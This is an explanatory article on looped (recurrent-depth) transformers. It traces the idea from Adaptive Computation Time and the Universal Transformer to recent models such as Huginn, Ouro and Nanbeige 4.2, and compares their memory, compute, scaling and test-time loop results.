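# Looped and recurrent-depth transformers

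## How does a transformer reuse its layers, and where did the idea come from?

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, is a neural network for text that sends each piece of its input through the same group of layers several times. An ordinary transformer, the design behind most current language models, has separate weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every layer. A looped one stores fewer layers and reuses them, so it computes more per word without taking up more storage. The idea is about ten years old, but it drew little attention outside the field before September 2026, when a news report said that OpenAI's model Astra uses it.

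### What a layer does

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, short strings that are often words and sometimes parts of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 possible tokens and uses 8,192 numbers in each vector (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). A token's vector is its first hidden state. Every layer updates the hidden state, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for each possible next token.

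A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. The layer computes query, key and value vectors from each hidden state. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. Serret likens this to a database lookup that returns a weighted blend of all the records instead of a single one. The second part is a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Both parts add their result to the hidden state instead of replacing it. This addition requires a layer's input and output to have the same size, which was 512 numbers in the original transformer of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The matching sizes also make looping possible, because a layer can take its own output as input.

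The original transformer had six layers in the part that reads the input and six in the part that writes the output. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers. Both numbers are fixed, and every token goes through all the layers whether it is hard or easy. Gouws and Dehghani (2018), in *Moving Beyond Translation with the Universal Transformer*, illustrate the waste with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A reader needs the end of the sentence to understand "bank" but not "I", yet an ordinary transformer uses the same amount of computation on both.

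A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Because tokens don't attend to later ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, and the model can store them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows with the length of the text and with the number of layers, because each layer has its own keys and values.

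### The loop, and what it saves

In a looped transformer one group of layers, the shared block, runs again and again:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), e)

Here f is the shared block, h(t) is the hidden state after t loops, and e is the embedded input. The weights inside f are the same on every loop, and only the hidden state changes. Feeding e back in each time keeps the original text available even if the hidden state moves far from it. Designs differ in whether they feed e back in and in how much of the model they loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes two models from 2025 that show the range. Ouro runs its entire stack of layers four times. Huginn, by Geiping and colleagues, loops only a core of four layers, with two unshared layers before it and two after, and lets the user choose the number of loops.

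A shared block of 4 layers that runs 8 times has the same effective depth as an ordinary model with 32 separate layers, because each token goes through 32 layer computations in both. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) give the standard estimates for weights and computation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A layer whose hidden state has d numbers holds about 12d² weights, and each use of a weight takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. With d = 4,096, a layer has about 201 million weights. The table compares the two models and includes a plain 4-layer model for reference. Its figures leave out the embedding table and the computation for comparing queries with keys, which depends on the length of the text, and they assume 16-bit numbers in the cache.

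| | 4 layers, run once | 4 layers, run 8 times | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective depth | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Layer weights | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Operations per token | 1.6 billion | 12.9 billion | 12.9 billion |
| Cache per token | 64 KiB | 512 KiB | 512 KiB |

So compared with an ordinary model of equal depth, the loop saves seven eighths of the memory for layer weights and nothing else. The amount of arithmetic is nearly the same. In the models from *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026), the extra layer that mixes e back in adds 1.7% to the operations at two loops and 6.7% at eight. Those models keep a few unshared layers at either end, as Huginn does, so looping saves a smaller share of their weights. At eight loops, the looped model has 31% as many weights as the ordinary one.

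The commercial-scale open model Nanbeige 4.2 also reuses its layers, running a stack of 22 twice for 44 layer computations. Raschka, who writes explainers on model design, points out that the second pass adds no storage but almost doubles the computation needed to run the model.

Looping enlarges the key-value cache because the weights repeat from loop to loop but the hidden states do not. Each loop produces new keys and values, and by default the model stores them all. The smaller Ouro model, which has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers, stores 768 KiB per token when it runs four loops, according to *LoopKV* (2026). At that rate, the cache takes up more memory than the weights (about 2.8 GB at 16 bits) after some 3,600 tokens, the length of a longish article. By then, the larger cache has offset much of the memory saved by reusing weights.

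This may be fixable. The obvious remedy is to let all loops share one cache, but *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) notes that in published results some models get only slightly worse with a shared cache while others get clearly worse. Training models to share a cache from the start seems to work better. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers*, Monea, Ramji and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to a billion weights in which only the first loop writes a full cache. Later loops read that cache and keep their own short window of 64 tokens. With five loops and a text of 4,096 tokens, the cache shrank by a factor of 4.7, and the models predicted text better than looped models with full caches did. No published work has shown the same at the size of a leading commercial model.

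### Adaptive Computation Time

*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) counts the Neural GPU and Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) among looping's direct ancestors. The Neural GPU, a network from the mid-2010s, learned algorithms by applying one convolution repeatedly. Graves introduced ACT in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), a year before the transformer existed. Raschka traces looping only as far back as Mixture-of-Recursions, a recent design in which a learned router gives each token its own number of passes.

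Graves, then at Google DeepMind, worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a single state vector forward, normally updating it once per element. ACT lets the network make several updates before moving on, and the network learns how many to make during training. After each update n, a halting unit uses the current state to compute a halting value h_n between 0 and 1. The network adds up these values and stops at the first step N where the sum reaches 0.99. The threshold is just under 1 so that a single step can be enough. Each step before the last is weighted by its halting value, and the last step gets the remainder, R = 1 − (h_1 + … + h_(N−1)), so that the weights sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of the outputs of all N steps, and the state carried forward is the average of their states with the same weights.

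Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running sum is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, so the process stops at step 3. The remainder is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the three outputs have weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in the average. The third halting value affects only the decision to stop.

More steps tend to mean fewer errors, so without a penalty a network would use as many as it could. ACT therefore adds a penalty for each element based on N + R, which is 3.2 here. Training minimises the prediction error plus τ times the sum of N + R over the sequence, a sum Graves calls the ponder cost. R is included because N is a whole number, so a small change in the network's weights usually leaves N unchanged and gives training no signal. If training raises the first two halting values slightly, R shrinks, and once they sum to 0.99 the third step is dropped. N + R jumps at that point, and Graves ignored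 the jump in training. When the penalty was based on the expected number of steps instead, Graves found that networks gave step one nearly all the weight in the average but kept running, and made the final vectors so large that they still dominated it.

The experiments, now ten years old, used small networks. In the first, the network had to determine whether a vector of up to 64 ones and minus ones contained an odd number of ones. Without ACT it was wrong almost 40% of the time (guessing gives 50%). With ACT and a penalty of 0.03 or less, the mean error fell below 5%. On chains of logic operations, the share of sequences with any mistake fell from about 20% to virtually zero. ACT networks solved addition perfectly, and the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of digits. Sorting improved less, with error falling from around 12% to 6%, and the best networks used about nine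 times the computation.

ACT hardly helped networks predict the next character of Wikipedia text, the task closest to modern use. Still, the networks distributed the extra steps sensibly. They took extra steps at the spaces between words and even more at commas and full stops, but not at random ID numbers, where further computation could not have improved the guess.

The method's weak point was the penalty τ. Graves tried values between 0.0001 and 1, training 20 networks for each, and described the behaviour as "quite sensitive" to the choice. On the logic task, networks with a high penalty fell back to one step and gained nothing, while those with a low penalty solved the task but the number of steps varied widely from run to run. Penalties that worked for one task did not reliably work for another.

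Graves compared ACT with networks that made a single update per element, so the gains could have come from taking more steps, from varying the number of steps, or from both. *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) separated the two changes by repeating every input a fixed number of times. Fixed repetition did as well as ACT or better on the tasks considered, which included parity and addition, so much of the benefit probably came from the repetition itself.

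### The Universal Transformer

Two years after ACT, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) applied the idea of repeating a layer to the transformer in *Universal Transformers*. Their model loops over depth, whereas a recurrent network loops along the sequence from one element to the next. The Universal Transformer updates all tokens at once, as a standard transformer does, then applies the same attention and feed-forward steps to the results (some versions use a convolution instead of the feed-forward step). Its running time therefore depends on the number of loops rather than on processing the text one token at a time, and each token can attend to all the others on every loop.

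Before each loop, the model adds a pattern of sine waves to the hidden states that encodes both the token's position and the loop number. Without this step embedding, nothing in the input would directly indicate which loop the model was on, since every loop uses the same weights. The model also applies ACT to each token separately. When a token's halting values reach the threshold, the model stops updating that token's hidden state and copies it forward while other tokens continue to change. This per-token halting is the original form of early exit, and it directly addresses the "bank" problem.

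The results were strong by the standards of 2018. On bAbI, a set of 20 simple reasoning tasks about short stories, an ordinary transformer trained on all the tasks together had an average error of 22.1% and failed 12 of them. The Universal Transformer had an average error of 0.47%, or 0.29% with halting, and failed none. Tokens also went through more loops when the question required more facts, averaging 2.3 loops for one supporting fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. The models also learned to copy, reverse and add strings of digits of length 40, and were then tested on length 400. The Universal Transformer got 91% of the characters right in copying, against 53% for the ordinary transformer, and 34% against 7% in addition. It got the whole sum right only 2% of the time, so it had hardly learned an algorithm for addition. The Neural GPU had already reached 100% on these tasks, using a specially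 staged training programme.

LAMBADA is a cleaner test of halting. The task is to guess the last word of a passage, which is predictable only from the wider context. Performance is measured by perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With halting, the model averaged 8.2 loops and reached a perplexity of 142. Versions with a fixed 8 or 9 loops reached 202 and 239, so the gain did not come from extra depth alone. Accuracy differed only slightly, at 19% with halting and 18% and 17% with 8 and 9 fixed loops.

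On English–German translation, the Universal Transformer scored 28.9 and the ordinary transformer 28.0 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations. The 28.9 came from a version without halting; adding halting made translation marginally worse. The comparison matched the number of weights but not compute, because the looped model used its weights repeatedly and so did more arithmetic per token.

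"Universal" is a term from computability theory, where a universal system can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough memory and time. An ordinary transformer cannot, if its numbers have finite precision, because it performs a fixed number of sequential steps and a long enough input will need more. Dehghani and colleagues argue that looping removes this limit, because a Universal Transformer is exactly a Neural GPU if its attention step does nothing, its other step is a convolution, and the number of loops equals the input length. The argument does not need learned halting, but it does need the number of loops to grow with the input, so a model that always runs four loops, as Ouro does, is not universal in this sense. Universality also doesn't guarantee that training will find a solution, as the 2% on addition shows, and a later test found a similar problem with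 learned halting. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a Universal Transformer with ACT to tell whether one point in a network of links can be reached from another. The number of loops it learned to use barely grew as the paths got longer, and from 8 links onward it did no better than chance.

Separate layers nonetheless prevailed, most likely because looping used computation less efficiently. Kaplan and colleagues found that looped transformers performed slightly better than ordinary ones with the same number of weights, but slightly worse with the same amount of computation. Enlarging the shared block to make up for the missing weights does not help much, since every added weight then runs on every loop. *MoEUT* (Csordás, Irie and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason Universal Transformers never became popular for language modelling. Looping later returned, first in theoretical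 work such as that of Giannou and colleagues in 2023, then in Huginn and Ouro in 2025, and in Nanbeige 4.2 and NVIDIA's Dory-4B in 2026.

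## What can repeated layers do as well as new ones, and what do they do worse?

A repeated layer can only do something new if the hidden states have changed. Even with this restriction, a small transformer can act as a general-purpose computer when it runs in a loop. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) worked out the weights for such a transformer in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. The program is part of the input, and the weights contain only what is needed to carry out one instruction.

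### One instruction per loop

The input to this machine is a row of vectors divided into a scratchpad for intermediate results, a memory that holds numbers, and a list of instructions. Every vector includes its position in the row, in binary. The scratchpad also holds a program counter, which is the position of the next instruction. To fetch an item, attention uses a stored position as the query and the positions of all the vectors as keys. Only the matching position gets the highest score, so attention copies the vector there into the scratchpad.

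The machine has one instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c), short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction c. Otherwise, it continues with the next instruction. With unlimited memory, this instruction is enough to write any computer program.

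Suppose that address a holds 3, address b holds 5, and instructions 1 and 2 are both SUBLEQ(a, b, 7). The first loop goes as follows:

1. The program counter is 1, so attention copies instruction 1 into the scratchpad.
2. Two attention heads, which work in parallel, fetch the 3 and the 5.
3. Feed-forward layers do the subtraction. In four-bit binary they flip the digits of 3 (0011 becomes 1100) and add 1, which gives 1101, the code for −3. Adding 5 (0101) and dropping the carry leaves 0010, or 2.
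4. Attention writes the 2 to address b.
5. Since 2 is positive, the program counter moves to 2.
6. A last layer rounds away the small errors that attention leaves behind.

On the second loop the same weights compute 2 − 3 = −1, and the program counter jumps to 7. Every program ends with an instruction that subtracts zero and jumps to itself, so further loops change nothing.

This takes nine layers. Giannou and colleagues then extended the instruction to call functions such as matrix multiplication. With the procedure written in the input, thirteen layers are enough to approximately invert a matrix or train a small neural network by gradient descent. A longer program needs more loops but not more layers. For example, running 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 loops.

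The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Giannou and colleagues set the weights by hand and warn that their design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". Memory is also limited to the length of the input, and longer inputs need slightly larger vectors because positions take more binary digits. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves a similar result for a looped 23-layer network without attention, so the loop seems to matter more than the transformer.

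### How much looping is enough?

Running one loop per instruction is slow. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that a looped transformer can solve two problems even if the number of loops grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so that doubling the input adds one loop. It can recognise any regular language, which means tracking a system with a fixed number of states through a sequence of changes. It can also solve graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a path leads from one point in a network to another.

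In the proof for connectivity, each loop doubles the length of the paths the model can detect. The model first marks every pair of points that has a direct link. On each loop, it marks points i and j as connected if it has already marked a connection from i to some point k and from k to j. The marks cover paths of up to 2 links after one loop, 4 after two and 8 after three. Ten loops are enough for 1,000 points, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The shared block has 2 layers, with 17 unshared layers before it and 1 after, so the effective depth is 38 for 1,000 points and only 58 for a million. However, the construction needs n³ blank tokens of working space for n points, which is a billion tokens for 1,000 points.

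These positive results need no unproved assumption, but the claim that an ordinary fixed-depth transformer cannot solve the same problems does. Fixed-depth transformers can only solve problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a fixed number of highly parallel steps can handle. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ excludes connectivity and the harder regular languages, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, a fixed-depth model could solve these problems only if its width grew faster than any polynomial in the input length, and a logarithmic number of chain-of-thought steps would not be enough either. Even logarithmic depth is probably not enough to evaluate arbitrary logic circuits.

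Looping isn't necessary for inputs of limited size. The same construction fits connectivity on up to 128 points into an ordinary 32-layer model. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, and each doubling of the series took about 4.8 more layers. This is good evidence that the task requires depth, but because the layers were all separate, it doesn't show that training can get the same result from repeated ones. The Universal Transformer's failure to add loops for longer paths suggests that training repeated layers to do this can be difficult.

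### Reasoning and memory in trained models

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared a model that loops k layers L times with two ordinary models: one with kL separate layers, which gives it the same effective depth, and one with only k layers.

On artificial reasoning tasks, looping one layer worked almost as well as using separate layers. A single layer looped 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers correctly 99.6% of the time. Twelve separate layers scored 100%, and a single layer without looping scored 0%. In another task, the model had to jump back through a string of letters 32 times, each time to a place determined by the letter it had just found. One layer looped six times scored 99.5%, and six separate layers scored 99.6%. On chains of arithmetic modelled on school maths problems, one layer looped eight times and eight separate layers both scored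 73.2%.

Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. The largest had 24 separate layers and about a billion weights. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) and average scores on four groups of tests (higher is better).

| | 24 separate layers | 12 layers, run twice | 12 layers, run once | 4 layers, run 6 times | 4 layers, run once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
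| Perplexity | 7.40 | 7.90 | 8.16 | 8.79 | 10.12 |
| Facts from memory | 11.2 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Questions about a given text | 33.9 | 30.8 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 13.8 |
| Maths word problems | 29.3 | 34.3 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning primitives | 47.5 | 51.2 | 35.7 | 56.9 | 19.4 |

The reasoning primitives are small puzzles such as "a = 1, c = a, what is c?". With 4 stored layers, looping closed about half of the gap to the 24-layer model on recalling facts, 61% on questions about a text and 77% on maths problems, and it scored higher than the 24-layer model on the primitives. This makes sense if storing facts depends on the number of weights, while reasoning depends mostly on the number of steps. However, the reasoning scores look noisy, since it would be odd if 4 looped layers were really better at the primitives than 12.

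Improving one ability may not have to weaken the other. When Saunshi and colleagues looped only the middle layers and kept separate ones at either end, the score for facts rose to 11.0, almost level with the full model, although the maths score fell to 28.3. They also trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed successive blocks towards similar, but not identical, weights. With the best setting, perplexity stayed the same (7.38), facts improved slightly, and the maths score rose from 29.3 to 36.4. At least some of the benefit therefore seems to come from layers doing similar things, which doesn't require the model to have fewer weights. Weaker versions of the penalty helped less, and one reduced the score on the primitives.

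### The price of a loop

Perplexity was worse in all these looped models than in the ordinary model with the same arithmetic. In April 2026, Schwethelm and colleagues put a number on the loss. They trained 116 models with an effective depth of 20, running the shared block 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. The looped models had two unshared layers at each end and a shared block of 8, 4 or 2 layers, so more loops meant fewer stored weights but nearly the same arithmetic per token. They then fitted one formula to all the results:

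L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

L is the prediction error on new text, N_once the number of weights that run once, N_rec the number in the shared block, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants, as in standard scaling laws. The exponent φ is new, and it measures how much the extra loops help. If φ were 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r separate blocks, and if it were 0, the extra loops would have no benefit. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block 4 times is therefore about as good as having 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 separate blocks, but takes as much computation as running 4.

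An ordinary 20-layer model with a billion weights has 50 million per layer. A looped version with 4 unshared layers and 4 shared layers that run 4 times stores only 8 layers, or about 410 million weights including the part that feeds the input back in. Each unshared layer counts once and each shared layer counts 1.9 times, for a total of 11.6 layers, or 580 million weights. So the looped model predicts text about as well as an ordinary 580M model trained on the same number of tokens, but takes as much compute to train as the 1B model. When Schwethelm and colleagues compared the best models for each training budget, every looped design did worse than the ordinary model, and the gap grew with the number of loops. The gap remained in a test with 20 times the largest budget.

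The exponent φ depends on the loop's design and training. Sending the training signal back through only the later loops, a common shortcut, reduced φ to 0.38. Carrying two parallel hidden states from loop to loop, known as hyperconnections, raised it to 0.65. Feeding the input back in was essential, since a model without it failed to train. The mixing method seems to matter much less. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) found that a fixed 50/50 mix did about as well as learned rules.

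Schwethelm and colleagues also fitted φ separately for different kinds of test. It was 0.58 for factual knowledge and 0.71 for questions about a given text, the same ranking that Saunshi and colleagues found. On maths and reasoning primitives, the models differed no more than repeated runs did, so the experiment does not show whether repeated layers have an advantage in reasoning. Such an advantage might only appear in models with more training.

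### Gains in larger models

Several developers nonetheless report benefits from looping. Part of the disagreement arises because comparisons hold different quantities equal. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports that Parcae, a looped model with 770 million weights, matches an ordinary model with 1.3 billion after training on the same data. This is compatible with a φ well below 1, because the comparison does not require the two models to use the same amount of computation.

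The results for Nanbeige 4.2, which runs its 22 layers twice, are harder to interpret. According to *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the base model scores 63.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, against 47.6 for its predecessor and 51.8 for Qwen3.5-4B. The models are similar in size, but the second pass adds computation, and the developers also gave Nanbeige 4.2 more and better training data than its predecessor. Its gain over its predecessor was larger on MMLU-Pro than on school maths, where the score rose from 85.9 to 92.7. The maths score had less room to rise, but looping would not be expected to produce large gains in knowledge, so much of the improvement probably came from the data. In the developers' tests of the design, two passes gave the best trade-off, and more passes added little while making training slower and less stable. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple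 Silicon*, found that the second pass also effectively doubles the peak memory for attention when the model is in use.

Loopie and LOOM are mixture-of-experts models. Each of their layers contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so the models store far more weights than they use on any one token. *Loop the Loopies!* compares Loopie, which stores 20 billion weights and uses 2 billion per token, with an ordinary model that stores 30 billion and uses 3 billion. Loopie has 27 layers and runs each one twice before moving to the next. Loopie clearly outperformed the ordinary model, and its developers describe the two as matched in compute.

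The models were trained on the same number of tokens and for the same measured time on the same hardware, but Loopie did about 1.42 times as much arithmetic in its layers. Because it has fewer stored layers, it needs less memory for intermediate results during training, which left room to process twice as many examples at once on each device. The chips then worked more efficiently, which made up for the extra arithmetic. This is a fair comparison for someone paying for training time, but the speed-up depends on the hardware and may not carry over to answering questions.

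*Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing models at equal arithmetic. It identifies two reasons why looped mixture-of-experts models usually stop at two loops: the hidden states grow with each loop until they become unstable, and the router keeps choosing the same experts. Its design, LOOM, limits the growth and gives each loop its own router. In a model with 700 million weights, perplexity fell from 18.36 without looping to 17.37 with two loops and 16.54 with five, at nearly equal arithmetic. The paper appears to keep the arithmetic level by using fewer experts per loop, 12 with two loops and 4 with five. Average accuracy on standard tests rose only slightly, from 38.84% to 39.53%. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, it rose more, from 42.4% to 47.7% with nine loops, but that comparison did not match arithmetic.

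Separate routers can also make repeated layers more like new ones. If each loop uses different experts, a token passes through new weights on every loop, much as it does at each layer of an ordinary model. The value of φ from models without experts may therefore understate how well repeated layers work in designs like LOOM.

*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (November 2026) lets later loops attend to keys and values stored at different layers of earlier loops, in addition to using the previous loop's final hidden states. One version restarts every loop from the original embeddings and gets all its earlier results through these stored keys and values. Because the design relies on them, a fair test would need to match cache memory as well as weights and arithmetic.

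| | Equal | Different | Result for looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunshi and colleagues, against 24 layers | Tokens, arithmetic | Stored weights | Worse perplexity, often better reasoning |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Effective depth, training arithmetic | Stored weights | Worse prediction |
| *Nanbeige4.2-3B*, against similar models | Stored weights, roughly | Training data, arithmetic | Better scores |
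| *Loop the Loopies!* | Tokens, training time | Arithmetic, stored weights | Better scores |
| He and colleagues, 700M model | Arithmetic, nearly | Effective depth, experts per loop | Better perplexity, similar accuracy |

### Is it the loop that helps?

Even with equal arithmetic, a comparison between looped and ordinary transformers depends on which ordinary model is used. Looped models typically rescale the hidden state between loops and add the input back in. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) applied the same changes to an ordinary transformer without looping it. At the largest regular budget, the standard transformer needed 1.25 times as much computation as this modified one to predict text equally well.

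They also trained models that run the middle block twice, with either shared weights or separate weights for each pass. The standard transformer needed 1.34 times as much computation to match the version with separate weights. Sharing the weights increased the computation needed by a factor of about 1.06, which reduced the looped model's advantage over the standard transformer to roughly 1.26. The unlooped model with the same rescaling and added input had almost exactly the same advantage. If the looped model had been compared only with the standard transformer, nearly all of that gain would have appeared to come from the loop.

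This result is more favorable to looping than that of Schwethelm and colleagues, whose looped models performed clearly worse than models without loops. One likely reason is that they kept the effective depth fixed, so each added loop meant fewer stored layers. Chen and colleagues let looped models get deeper and tuned the balance between model size and training tokens for each design. Even so, the best number of passes was between one and two at every budget.

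That changed when the models saw the same data repeatedly. Chen and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens ten times, and the best number of loops rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest. Adding loops matched the best result from enlarging an unlooped model, and used 2.2 times less computation. Larger models began to memorise the training text, and this overfitting seemed to depend on how many weights they stored rather than how many layers they ran. Looping could therefore become more attractive if developers run short of new text. But 100 million tokens is a tiny fraction of the 28 trillion used for Nanbeige 4.2, and it is unclear whether the advantage would hold at that scale.

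## Do more loops at test time give better answers?

A user can change the number of loops in a looped transformer after training, because the weights don't fix it. A model could then run a few loops on an easy question and many on a hard one. This is only useful if the answers keep improving with more loops. In published language models they do improve, but usually only up to about the number of loops used in training, and some models get worse beyond it.

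### Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, tested the idea with Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that they trained on 800 billion tokens. Huginn predicts a token as follows:

1. Two entry layers turn the text into the embedded input e, which has 5,280 numbers per token.
2. The hidden state starts as random numbers.
3. On each loop, a learned matrix mixes the hidden state with e, and the four layers of the shared block process the result.
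4. After the last loop, two exit layers convert the hidden state into probabilities.

The random start encourages the loop to settle on the same result wherever it begins. The number of loops in training was also random, with an average of 32. It was usually lower but occasionally much higher, so the model had to learn to predict well after different numbers of loops. The training signal went back through only the last eight loops, which limited memory use. This shortcut made loops less valuable in Schwethelm and colleagues' experiments. The entry layers still learned from every example, because e enters on every loop.

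With r loops, the effective depth is 2 + 4r + 2, or 132 at 32 loops and 260 at 64. Training such a deep model was difficult, and two earlier runs failed. In one, the hidden states of all tokens became identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the hidden state from the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. Geiping and colleagues avoided these failures by normalising the hidden state more often and cutting the learning rate.

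The table shows Huginn's accuracy in percent on three multiple-choice tests. SciQ has simple science questions, WinoGrande has questions about what an ambiguous word refers to, and MMLU has exam questions from many subjects.

| Loops | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 47.1 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 25 |
| WinoGrande | 49.4 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 50 |
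| MMLU | 23.6 | 23.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 | 25 |

Accuracy on SciQ levels off by 16 loops, while accuracy on MMLU only rises above chance at about that point. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy went from 0% with one loop to 42% with 32. On the harder questions of the ARC science test, Huginn benefited from more loops when the prompt included worked examples. It stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with only the question, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The published results for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, look wrong. The score jumps from 48.7% at 16 loops to 65.2% at 32, although a chart in the same paper shows it near its peak at 8. The table of results probably mixes two ways of scoring.

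These curves overstate the benefit of looping, because a model trained to run about 32 loops works badly when stopped after one. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that always made a single pass. After 180 billion tokens, it scored 46.4% on the easier ARC questions. The looped model scored 34.0% with one loop and 53.6% with 32, a gain of about 20 points, but it beat the single-pass version by only about 7. On GSM8K, the single-pass version scored about 2% and the looped model with 32 loops scored about 10%, which is a larger relative gain but from a very low starting score.

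Geiping and colleagues write in their abstract that Huginn improves "up to a computation load equivalent to 50 billion parameters". The figure refers to the amount of computation, not the quality of the answers. The entry and exit layers have about 1.5 billion weights that run once, and the shared block has another 1.5 billion that run 32 times, for a total of about 50 billion weight uses per token. Huginn's answers were roughly as good as those of the first OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The later OLMo-2, also with 7 billion, scored 60.6% on MMLU against Huginn's 31.4%. OLMo-2 had five times as much training data, so the gap doesn't show that looping was a bad use of computation, but Huginn was far below the level of a good 50-billion-weight model.

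### Ouro, and what happens past the trained number of loops

Ouro came out eight months after Huginn and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion weights (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). They began with eight loops, but the prediction error kept spiking, so they reduced the number to four. They also trained "Thinking" versions that write a chain of thought before answering.

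The smaller base model scored higher than Qwen3-4B, a conventional model with 4 billion weights, on GSM8K (78.9% against 72.9%) but lower on MMLU (67.4% against 73.2%). With four loops, the smaller model does somewhat more computation per token than Qwen3-4B, and the two models had different training data.

The next table shows how Ouro performs when it runs more or fewer loops than the four used in training. OlympiadBench is a set of competition problems in maths and science.

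| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1.4B base | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| OlympiadBench, 1.4B Thinking | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| OlympiadBench, 2.6B Thinking | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the second loop, and the fourth adds little. Beyond four loops, the base model's score falls slowly, but the larger Thinking model loses almost half its score. One likely reason is that a long chain of thought gives small errors many more chances to lead to a wrong answer. On a set of harmful requests, however, the base models' answers become safer with more loops, even beyond four.

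Other models level off instead of declining. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights with an average of eight loops and then ran up to 16. The gains stopped at around eight. They fitted the prediction error L after T loops with

L(T) = L_floor + Z e^(−zT/μ)

where μ is the average number of loops in training, L_floor is the lowest error the model can reach, and Z and z are fitted constants. Training with more loops lowers the floor, but it also slows the approach to it. A model trained with 12 loops needs twice as many at test time as one trained with 6 to get equally close to its own floor. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports a similar plateau for a large 2025 model, evidently Huginn.

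Huginn and Parcae were trained with random numbers of loops, whereas Ouro always used four after the early phase of training. This may be why Ouro gets worse with extra loops at test time and the others don't, but the models differ in many other ways.

Zhu and colleagues also tested where the benefit of looping comes from. They trained small models, with 1 to 40 million weights, to memorise the birth dates, employers and other details of invented people. The models stored about 2 bits per weight whether they ran one loop or four, so looping did not let them remember more. Other models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, such as (a × b) + c, and give the remainder after division by 23 without writing any intermediate steps. On expressions with up to 24 operations, three layers looped four times got 92.2% right, three layers without looping got 11.0%, and twelve separate layers got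 34.8%. Training could in principle have given the twelve separate layers the same repeating weights, so the loop seems to have made the procedure easier to learn. These results fit the split between facts and reasoning that Saunshi and colleagues found, although the models were tiny.

### Why extra loops can fail

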